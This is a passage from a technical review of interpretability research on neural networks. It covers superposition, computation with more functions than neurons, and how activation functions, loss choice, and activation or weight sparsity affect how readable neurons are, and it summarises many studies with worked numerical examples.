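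*Sparse Transformer* (2026) makes a larger change to the activation rule. It uses a language model layer with 8,192 neurons and a rule called TopK, which lets only the most active neurons contribute. The researchers trained an ordinary dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate this layer, and it did so closely. Readable neurons can therefore be compared with a compressed version of the same computation, on features learned from real text. But the two layers differ in both width and activation rule. A third layer, with 8,192 neurons and no TopK, would separate the two effects.

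Measuring superposition in such networks requires an estimate of how many features they have. Bereska and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each learned feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy models, this estimate correlated with the known values at 0.94.

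Someone could apply this measure to transformers that differ only in their activation function. Errors that affect every model equally would matter less in this comparison than in an absolute count. For example, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* describes how shared words can be confused with superposition, which should happen whichever function the model uses. Other errors could differ between models. Heap and colleagues found that even a random ReLU network can make data easier to describe sparsely, so an autoencoder might find more features in a ReLU layer even if the layer doesn't have more superposition. To reduce this problem, researchers could also measure the residual stream, where no activation function acts directly on the coordinates.

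### What else changes with the function

Even with a perfect count, a difference between two activation functions might come from training rather than from the functions themselves. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, one of five gated networks with SiLU failed to learn modular addition, reaching 31.5% accuracy while the others reached about 99.6%. If that had been the only SiLU run, someone might have attributed the network's unusual representation to SiLU. Unfinished training, which produced apparent superposition in earlier toy experiments, could also affect one function more than another.

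Activation functions can also lead to different losses. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU in language models of up to 30 billion parameters. The gap in training loss grew with scale and reached 1%, even though the two versions had equal parameter counts and required equal computation. A model with a lower loss may have learned more features, which could raise its feature count regardless of how the activation function affects overlap. Comparing models at equal loss would help, but then one of them would have had more training.

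Activation sparsity is harder to hold constant because changing the activation function also changes sparsity. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares ReLU and SiLU in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The paper suggests that smooth functions improve performance only slightly, so ReLU and SiLU would be a good pair for the missing experiment. But if the ReLU model had more superposition, its sparser activations might be the reason, so researchers would need to vary sparsity separately, for example with a training penalty.

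Researchers can also change an activation function's gradients during training while leaving its final outputs alone. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) tests several activation functions, including NoisyReLU, in image classifiers and a small language model. NoisyReLU adds noise to negative inputs during training, so that inactive units still receive gradients, and becomes ordinary ReLU afterwards. The paper measures performance and activation sparsity but not superposition. Comparing the number of features in networks trained with ReLU and with NoisyReLU would come close to the test of masked gradients proposed earlier, although the noise itself could also affect which features share neurons.

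## Whether a nonlinear layer can compute more functions than it has neurons

Most of the toy models so far store features and then reconstruct them. A layer in a real network also has to compute new features from existing ones, such as "this review is negative" from "contains *not*" and "contains *good*". A layer does this in superposition if it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

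A layer that can store features can't necessarily compute with them. In the ReLU toy model, the activation function only filters interference at the output, where every feature has its own unit. When a layer computes with features, the activation function has to perform the computation on neurons that several features share, and it turns interference into errors. For example, two features with opposite directions can cancel out.

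The limit on linear readouts holds for any activation function and applies to computed functions as well as stored features. A linear readout of n neurons can explain on average at most n/N of the variance of N uncorrelated functions. When N is larger than n, the readout therefore always has errors, and either a later nonlinearity has to remove them or the task has to tolerate them.

### The absolute-value circuit

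Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden ReLU neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, which ranged from −1 to 1 when present. Since |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f), each feature needs two neurons, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features if features don't share neurons. When features were present at least 30% of the time, each neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons served more than one, and at 0.1%, every neuron served many.

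Some of the sharing was lopsided. In an example that Elhage and colleagues give, a neuron computes

h = ReLU(2f₁ − f₂/2)

and adds h/2 to the first output and 2h to the second. If only f₂ is present, at −1, the second output correctly receives 1 and the first receives 0.25 instead of 0. If only f₁ is present, at 1, the first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 instead of 0. Another neuron fixes this by responding to f₁ and subtracting at least 4 from the second output, and the output ReLU then removes anything negative. The arrangement only saves neurons if the one doing the subtracting has other work as well.

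This was early evidence that training can produce shared circuits for a nonlinear task. But the network has a ReLU on each of its 100 outputs, which again gives every feature its own unit for filtering interference. A stricter test would use a linear readout.

### Half a million ANDs from ten thousand neurons

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues designed a layer that passes such a test. It takes d features, each 0 or 1, with at most k present at once, and computes the logical AND of every pair. The simplest way to do this is to give each pair its own neuron, ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which takes d(d − 1)/2 neurons.

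In their construction, each neuron instead connects to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of those features are present. Averaging all the neurons that connect to both features in a pair gives the AND of that pair.

For example, take 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and let each neuron connect to each feature with probability 0.1. There are 499,500 pairs, or about 50 for every neuron, and each pair has about 100 neurons that connect to both of its members. The average readings for the pair A and B are:

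| Features present | Reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and one other | 1.1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 0 |
| A and one other | 0.1 | 0 |
| Two others | 0.01 | 0 |

Each reading is an average over about 100 neurons, so it usually falls within about 0.03 of these values. The errors grow with the number of features present. With six features present, the reading for a pair is about 0.5 when only one of its two features is among them.

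The ReLU is essential here. Without it, the reading would be about −0.8 when two other features are present and −1 when none are, because the negative bias would no longer be clipped. More generally, a linear layer can't compute an AND, however many neurons it has.

Hänni and colleagues proved that, for fixed k and large d, a width of order log⁸ d/ε² is enough to read every pair to within ε on every allowed input. If the input features are in superposition, the width is of order √d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. These formulas describe growth and are a poor guide to practical sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸ d is about 25 billion for a million features. That is a twentieth of the 500 billion pairs, but an ε of 0.1 would multiply it by 100, making it larger than the number of pairs.

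### ANDs in a random layer

A second result of Hänni and colleagues is more surprising. A wide enough ReLU layer with random weights and no biases already contains all the pairwise ANDs, in the sense that a suitable linear readout can recover them. Four neurons with weights of 1 and −1 show why:

½ [ReLU(f₁ + f₂) + ReLU(−f₁ − f₂) − ReLU(f₁ − f₂) − ReLU(f₂ − f₁)]

This equals 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. In a random layer, the neurons fall into these four groups for every pair of features, according to the signs of their weights for the two features. The readout adds the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the rest. Other features add noise to each neuron, but if f₂ is absent, neurons that differ only in their weight for f₂ respond identically, so the noise cancels on average.

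A probe can therefore find the AND of two features in a layer that never learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain why researchers have been able to read arbitrary logical combinations of concepts from language models. It also makes such findings weaker evidence of computation in superposition, because the model may not use the combinations.

### Errors across layers

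Small errors can build up across the layers of a deep network. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that only correct errors, pushing each value back towards 0 or 1. They argue, with a proof sketch, that a network of width n can then imitate a logical circuit of width about n^1.5, again up to logarithmic factors, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Ignoring those factors, that is about a million logic gates per layer for n = 10,000.

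Half the layers in this design only correct errors, and this kind of overhead is why Linsefors doubts that error correction is worthwhile. The overhead is smaller when fewer circuits are active at once. In *Ping Pong Computation in Superposition*, Gibson (2025) shows how many small circuits can share one network without error, provided that exactly one of them is active at a time.

### How far the overloading can go

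Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits by counting. Suppose a network must be able to compute any ordered list of N pairwise ANDs, with its parameters determining which list. Different lists need different parameters, and there are so many lists that specifying one takes on the order of N log N bits. If the network has a fixed number of layers, each with an n × n weight matrix and a fixed number of bits per weight, then n must be at least of order

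√(N log N)

A layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n functions. Ignoring constants, that limit is about 7.5 million functions for 10,000 neurons, or 750 per neuron. The limit on storage is much higher, because the number of features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n.

Adler and Shavit also built a ReLU network that comes close to this limit, with a width of order √N log N. For a million ANDs, the lower bound gives about 4,500 neurons and the construction about 20,000, again ignoring constants. For features that take part in few ANDs, the network assigns each AND a random set of neurons and routes both of its input features to them. It keeps its inputs and outputs in superposition and makes no errors, so any number of these layers can be stacked. But it assumes that at most two features are present at a time. Allowing k features multiplies the required width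 by about k·2ᵏ and a logarithmic factor, and k·2ᵏ is over 10,000 for k = 10.

The construction of Hänni and colleagues needs far fewer neurons than the lower bound, but it doesn't contradict the bound. Computing all pairs is a single fixed task, so the parameters don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The construction also doesn't count the readout weights, and each pair needs its own set.

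The answer changes if we count only the dimensions of the stored vector. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store features along random directions and give every AND of two features its own threshold unit. By their formulas, for a million features with 10 present, about 1,400 dimensions are enough for each of the 500 billion ANDs to be correct on almost all inputs. Bringing the average number of wrong outputs close to zero takes slightly more, about 1,500, because one unusually large error in reading a feature can spoil many of the ANDs that include it. A narrow vector can therefore hold the information needed for an enormous number of ANDs, but computing them this way still takes one unit per AND, so the main limit is the number of units.

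The limit that Adler and Shavit proved depends on the number of parameters and applies to any activation function. Replacing ReLU with another activation function might change how close a network gets to that limit.

### What training finds for simple logical tasks

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 neurons to compute the pairwise ANDs of 100 features, exactly three of which were present in each input. The network learned to compute the 4,950 ANDs approximately. Unlike in the sparse construction, every neuron had a substantial weight for every feature, typically either 0.1 or −0.25, and contributed to every output. The readout combined four groups of neurons, much as the formula for a random layer does.

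The network used this circuit even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron. Newgas estimates that averaging over all the neurons reduces the error more than keeping each neuron's subset small, as long as few features are present. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours spreading the computation across neurons. With 10 or more features present, the network began to use cruder solutions, such as outputting 0.4(f₁ + f₂).

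This is a trained example of computation in superposition, but a similar pattern appeared when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. Training the first layer as well improved the loss by only a constant factor. The experiment also encourages the network to attempt every AND, because the loss gives equal total weight to cases where neither, one or both members of a pair are present, although both are very rarely present together.

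Training may avoid superposition if another solution is available. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a network that must recognise eight athletes from a first name and a last name. In the design that uses superposition, six neurons each respond to four of the athletes, and each athlete activates three neurons. "Peyton Manning" activates neurons 1, 3 and 5. The mismatched name "Peyton Ruth" activates only neurons 1 and 3, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the two.

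Only some of the neurons in a trained six-neuron network used this method. The others used a trick that needs just two neurons for any number of names, as long as no first or last name belongs to two athletes. Each first name gets its own score and the matching last name gets the opposite score, so a correct pair adds up to zero. If Peyton is +2, Manning is −2 and Ruth is −1, then "Peyton Ruth" gives 1 and the network rejects it. The trick works because the network only has to decide whether the name is famous. The result doesn't identify the person, which a language model would need to do to recall facts about them.

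### The dispute over 100 functions in 50 neurons

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to compute ReLU(fᵢ) for 100 sparse features with only 50 neurons. It did better than the naive solution, which computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. They concluded that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to a side effect of the design. The network represented its inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, which carried them past the neurons to the output. Because the directions weren't exactly perpendicular, a little of each feature leaked into the others' outputs. The neurons had to correct this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs, so their actual target was

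ReLU(f) + Mf

where the matrix M describes the leakage. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. Replacing M with random numbers brought the advantage back, and it grew with the size of those numbers up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. A network trained with leakage also returned to the naive loss as soon as they trained it further without leakage, so the leakage wasn't merely helping training to find a better solution.

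The ceiling on linear readouts explains why the advantage disappears when M is zero. The 100 target functions are then uncorrelated, so 50 neurons can explain at most half of their variance, and the naive solution already explains almost exactly half. If each feature is present 2% of the time, no set of 50 neurons with a linear readout could lower its squared error by even 1%, with any activation function. Leakage makes the targets correlated, which raises the ceiling. This fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons' weights lie mostly in the 50 directions that M amplifies most. But they did not work out the full mechanism, and a solution they built from M alone had a higher loss than the trained network.

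### Why the loss matters

If the naive solution is nearly optimal under squared error, something else must lead a network to share its neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the same kind of network to minimise the fourth power of the error. Heimersheim also worked on the two earlier studies.

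Raising errors to the fourth power penalizes one large error much more than many small ones. When one feature is present at full strength, the naive solution makes an error of 1 for half of the features and none for the others, so its average loss is 0.5 under either measure. If the network instead outputs 0.8 for whichever feature is present, the interference on each of the other 99 outputs must be at least about 0.08 on average, because there are only 50 neurons.

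| | Naive solution | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 0.5 | 0.006 |

Sharing is worse under squared error and nearly 90 times better under the fourth power.

As expected, the networks trained with squared error computed half of the functions and ignored the rest, while those trained with any exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, computed all 100 about equally well. With the fourth power, the outputs were about 0.81 of their correct values, close to the 0.8 in the example. The naive solution's loss was about 28 times the trained network's, a smaller ratio than in the example, probably because the real data include inputs with several features present.

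Each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. A linear readout identifies the feature from the set of neurons that is active. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every case they tried, the output for the second feature was the strongest.

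They also replaced the learned sets with sets designed to overlap as little as possible, using three adjustable numbers for all the weights. The loss was only 12% higher than the trained network's, so the sharing depends more on small overlaps than on which neurons are assigned to each feature.

This is good evidence that a trained layer can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, even with a linear readout. But the functions are easy, since each depends on a single feature and the neurons only have to filter out its negative values. Combining features, as an AND does, requires more of the shared neurons. A larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't check whether it used the same mechanism.

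### Networks that learn Bloom filters

The loss that language models minimise depends on softmax probabilities, not fourth powers. *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) used a loss of this kind with a small ReLU network. The network received a weighted mixture of a few tokens and had to assign equal probability to each of them and zero to all other tokens. The vocabulary had many more tokens than the network's residual stream had dimensions.

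The network learned something close to a Bloom filter, a compact way to check whether an item belongs to a set. Each token had its own small set of neurons. The hidden layer marked every neuron that belonged to at least one token in the input, regardless of the tokens' weights, and a token got a high score only if all of its neurons were marked. The earlier example of features that each turn on 5 of 1,000 neurons used the same rule. Here too, an absent token can occasionally get a high score because the tokens in the input happen to mark all of its neurons.

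The ReLU here discards how strongly each neuron is driven and keeps only whether any token drives it. Most inputs then have almost no error, and a few have a large one, such as an extra token in the output. This suits softmax, because small errors in low scores barely change its output. Gibson only partly explains the trained weights and warns that the toy network isn't direct evidence about larger models.

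### From possible circuits to language models

Softmax may therefore favor computation in superposition where squared error does not. But softmax is applied only at a language model's output, and most MLP layers affect that output through many later layers. Those layers are nonlinear and could remove small errors, as the output ReLUs do in the absolute-value network. Experiments would have to test whether this creates enough of an advantage for training to find shared circuits.

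Error correction would be one clue that a model computes more functions than it has neurons. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments that found plateaus in GPT-2 small, similar to the stable regions described earlier, and call them weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions later work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that reports correction of specific features in large language models. Either result could also come from a model that stores features in superposition but computes with one neuron per function, since it too would need to filter out interference.

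Nonlinearity is necessary for computation in superposition but not sufficient. The same 50 ReLU neurons computed functions jointly when trained with one loss, but each computed separate functions when trained with another. The constructions prove that efficient shared circuits exist, and a random layer already contains many of the functions, but neither is evidence that training makes a language model use them. Testing that requires counting the functions that later layers rely on. The measurement that Linsefors cites is a rough attempt at such a count, and it found fewer working parts than neurons.

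## Whether sparser activations make networks easier to interpret

When many neurons in a layer can be active at once, a network can easily spread a feature over several of them. If only a few could be active, or if large activations suppressed small ones, spreading would be harder, and training might give more features a neuron of their own. Suppose an input contains 10 features and at most 100 neurons can be active. Giving each feature its own set of 20 neurons would require 200 active neurons, which exceeds the limit, while giving each feature one neuron would require only 10.

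Sparse activations don't rule out superposition, though. In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons, at most 5% of the neurons were active at once, yet each neuron took part in about 50 features. Only experiments can show whether sparsity makes neurons easier to interpret in practice, and the results so far are mixed.

### The softmax linear unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make the neurons of language models more readable by replacing GELU with a function they called SoLU:

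SoLU(z) = z ⊙ softmax(z)

Here z is the vector of weighted inputs to the whole layer. GELU is close to z · sigmoid(1.7z), which scales each neuron by a number that depends only on that neuron. Softmax instead gives the neurons positive fractions that add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input reduces the outputs of all the others. With four neurons, this gives:

| Weighted inputs | SoLU outputs |
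|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The last two input vectors both have length 4. The one along a single neuron keeps 95% of its length, while the one spread over all four neurons keeps 25%.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding an extra LayerNorm after SoLU, a standard operation that subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. With it, SoLU models performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, at sizes up to 50 billion parameters.

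Three of the researchers then rated neurons without knowing which model each one came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, typically reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and 60 from each matching ordinary model.

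In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% with SoLU. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it, but with 60 neurons from each model, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, but they don't know why the benefit shrank.

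They also rated a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. It scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so part of the improvement may come from the LayerNorm.

Still, SoLU helped the researchers find things they had missed in ordinary models, especially in the first MLP layers. They found three separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, none of which responded to the English word. In a one-layer model, they found a neuron for text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. They could check this interpretation against the neuron's weights, because neurons in a one-layer model act almost directly on the scores for the next token. The base64 neuron raised the scores of tokens with random-looking mixtures of uppercase and lowercase letters and lowered those of common English words.

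### How LayerNorm may let superposition back in

Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that the LayerNorm had restored performance by restoring superposition. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over several neurons, but LayerNorm enlarges any vector that is small overall. Suppose a layer with four neurons represents one feature on the first neuron and another spread over the first two:

| Features present | Weighted inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
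|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron feature | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread feature | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Both | (5, 1, 0, 0) | (4.85, 0.02, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

After SoLU, the spread feature is about a seventh as long as the single-neuron feature. LayerNorm then gives both vectors the same length, so later layers can still use the spread feature when it occurs alone. When both features are present, the spread one almost disappears. A network could therefore keep some features on single neurons and others in spread-out directions, which would matter only when no single-neuron feature was active.

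LayerNorm also cancels the division in softmax, because softmax divides every neuron's value by the same sum and LayerNorm removes any scaling of the whole vector. The network therefore behaves exactly as if each neuron computed z · eᶻ by itself before LayerNorm. Large inputs still dominate, since inputs of 4 and 1 become 218 and 2.7.

This complicates the rating study, because the raters looked at activations before the LayerNorm. The size of those activations depends on the softmax sum, which has no effect on the network's output. A neuron's largest activations therefore tend to come from passages where it dominates the rest of the layer, and these may be the passages where its meaning is clearest. Some of the rise from 35% to 60% could reflect which passages the raters saw rather than a change in what the neurons represent.

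One of the researchers informally checked a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. They sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm, knowing which were which. Weak activations after the LayerNorm were much more likely to be unrelated to left or right, as one would expect if the neuron also carried other features at low strength.

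Elhage and colleagues regard these results as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because performance fell when they suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the network could use them again. But they originally added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, and these effects may also have contributed to the recovery. In the image classifiers described earlier, the damage from adding SoLU also depended heavily on the type of normalisation.

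They later warned that they had become more pessimistic about the rating method. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, especially for models designed to have clear strong activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found a similar problem in image models, where some neurons had several roles that were not visible in their highest activations.

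OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* also reports that automated explanations scored better on models trained with different activation functions. The activation function therefore seems to affect how easily people or language models can describe a neuron, but neurons being easier to describe doesn't prove that there is less superposition.

### Why one active neuron may still serve several features

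Making activations sparse enough can rule out superposition. If only one neuron can be active at a time, and it is either on or off, a layer of 1,000 neurons has only 1,000 possible active states. With exactly two active neurons, it would have 499,500. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models with one active neuron at a time, which eliminated superposition, but the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable.

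They explain this with cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise. It is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Their example has four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each predicts a different token. The model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. The rest of the time, it has to give each of the other three tokens a probability of 1/3, so its loss is ¾ ln 3. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model can always narrow the answer down to two tokens, and its loss is ln 2. The same calculation for squared error gives a different result:

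| Neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy favours a neuron that responds to two features over one that responds to a single feature, while squared error favours neither. Under cross-entropy, a neuron is more useful the more its state reveals about the next token, and it reveals most when it is on half the time. A rare feature can't activate a neuron that often, but a group of features can.

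The difference grows with the number of features. Suppose there are 100 neurons, with exactly one active at a time, and 1,000 equally common features that never occur together. If each neuron serves 10 features, the cross-entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. If 99 neurons serve one feature each and the last one serves the other 901, the cross-entropy is about 6.1. The squared error is 0.9 in both cases.

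Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture can't produce language models in which every neuron has one meaning, so they trained sparse autoencoders on already trained models instead. Because sparse autoencoders minimise squared error, the argument doesn't apply to them in the same way.

The argument gives strong reason to doubt that sparsity alone will give each feature its own neuron. It gives less reason to expect unreadable neurons, because it doesn't establish which features will share a neuron. In the example, every pairing gives the same loss because each feature predicts a different token. If A and B predicted the same token, a neuron that fired on both would give a loss of about 0.35, while pairing A with C would still give 0.69. Training with cross-entropy should therefore tend to produce neurons that group features with similar consequences, such as several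 kinds of car. Cammarata found groups like this in ordinary networks and considers them readable.

But features with similar consequences for the next token may not look similar to a person, and the experiments with one active neuron didn't produce neurons that each responded to a single feature. Allowing the neuron to fire at different strengths wouldn't remove the incentive to use it for two features either. If it fired at 1 for A and 2 for B, it would carry even more information about the next token while still representing both features.

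### Choosing between equally good solutions

If shared and dedicated neurons give the same loss, as in the squared-error example, changes to training might be enough to make neurons easier to interpret. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* demonstrated this in 2022. In its main task, a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons was trained with squared-error loss to recover 512 features from an input that compressed them into 64 dimensions. About eight features were present at a time.

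Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but differed greatly in how many neurons responded to only one feature. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one neuron that responded only to that feature. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of all the features.

The single-feature neurons had moderately negative biases, which filter out weak interference, as in the earlier toy models. The researchers therefore started every bias at about −1. No neuron was active at first, which kept gradients from reaching the weights, so they let the biases shrink gradually toward zero until neurons began to fire. The networks then learned mostly single-feature neurons even at low learning rates, and their loss was no higher.

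A more conventional method, a penalty on the size of the activations, gave similar results at its best setting. But the penalty works by changing which solution has the lowest total loss, whereas the initial bias affects which of several equally good solutions training finds. This is direct evidence that training determines how much neurons share features, one of the meanings of "cause" set out at the start.

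Even in this small network with negative initial biases, about 65 neurons, one more than the number of input dimensions, still responded to many features. In networks with 256 to 512 neurons, these biases also made the loss slightly worse. On a second task, computing absolute values, the networks with more single-feature neurons had a lower loss, but a negative initial bias wasn't always enough to produce those neurons.

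The results also provide little evidence about language models, which need to minimise cross-entropy and probably have more features than neurons in each layer. More neurons would help, but they require more computation. The researchers tried to offset this by leaving out connections at random, but leaving out even a modest number raised the loss so much that ordinary layers did better for the same computation. They also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

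### Making the weights sparse

Choosing the connections during training works better than removing them at random. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The neurons still used GELU, but each could read from and write to only a few of the residual stream's individual coordinates, called channels.

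The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the error below a fixed level, then counted the remaining connections. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 parts and 9 connections. Neurons in the first MLP layer write to two channels of the residual stream. The first channel is positive after either kind of opening quotation mark, and the second is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the second channel's value to the end of the string.

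Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It stores the depth as the size of a single channel's activation, which it computes by averaging over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list incorrectly, and it did. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description of a neuron's top examples.

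These models also had sparse activations, with only the largest quarter of values by magnitude allowed to be nonzero at each location inside a layer. Adding some activation sparsity to the weight sparsity improved the balance between performance and circuit size, but too much made it worse. Sparse weights also made values in the residual stream more concentrated, though training did not directly encourage this. With sparser weights, more neurons could be active before features began to share them. The number of connections therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of active neurons.

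The main drawback is the computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models with similar abilities. If the total number of parameters stays the same, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and a lower loss. However, it is still hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026.

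Weight sparsity didn't remove all sharing either. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over a few parts that also did other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful to the model regardless of how sparse its weights are, or that the layers may still be too narrow. Their models had thousands of neurons per layer, while sparse autoencoders can have millions of directions.

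Since it would be impractical to train the most capable models this way, they also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained maps between the two models' activations at every layer, so that a change to the sparse model could be translated into a change to the dense one. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and transferred the change, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different feature worked less well. If the method scales, people could use a sparse model to study one behaviour of a dense model without making the dense model sparse.

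### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models also have many neurons but use few at a time, because the router runs only a few experts on each token.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this with a version of the ReLU toy model in which each expert compresses and reconstructs the features separately. They compared a dense network that had 20 dimensions for 100 features with mixtures that split the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and the mixtures represented fewer as the number of experts rose. When only one expert runs at a time, features in different experts can't interfere, though features in the same expert still can.

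The dense network had lower reconstruction error, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This supports the earlier argument that superposition is worthwhile when dimensions are scarce, but it is in tension with the paper's suggestion that such models might become more interpretable without losing performance. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features have little superposition, so their results don't show that each neuron inside an expert has one meaning.

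Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, studied individual neurons in a language model design they call MoE-X. Unlike an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, MoE-X uses ReLU in its experts, and its router favors experts likely to have few active neurons. To avoid running every expert, the router treats each expert's weights as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates the probability that a neuron's weighted input is positive as Φ(μ/σ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that input. These estimates closely tracked the real number of active neurons.

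They trained small models on records of chess games, where the state of the board provides a known set of properties to look for. The coverage score is the average of how well the best neuron for each property detects it. The reconstruction score measures how well the neurons together recover the state of the board. All the models had similar losses.

| Design | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
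| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Mixture with ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU did worse than GELU on both measures, although human raters had favored SoLU. ReLU also did slightly worse in the dense models, even though Yang and colleagues report that, in separate experiments, sparser activations usually improved coverage. In the mixtures, ReLU clearly improved reconstruction but barely changed coverage. Sparser activations seem to help in some architectures and not in others, though small differences between single scores may be noise.

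Switching from a dense model to a mixture gave the largest improvement. But the comparison held the number of active parameters equal, so the mixtures had 16,384 neurons in total, compared with 4,096 in the dense models. A wider layer should have less superposition, and it also provides more candidates for the best detector of each property, which the coverage score is based on. The results therefore support making layers wide and sparse, but don't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity. A router can also make neurons look selective just by sending similar tokens to the same expert.

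Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on ordinary text. A language model described 1,000 neurons, then used its descriptions to predict which passages would activate each one. The passages covered every level of activation, which avoids the main weakness of the SoLU ratings. A small MoE-X scored about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and a medium-sized MoE-X scored better. MoE-X also predicted text better than GPT-2 models of the corresponding size, though it used about 50% more parameters per token.

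### Removing the activation function instead

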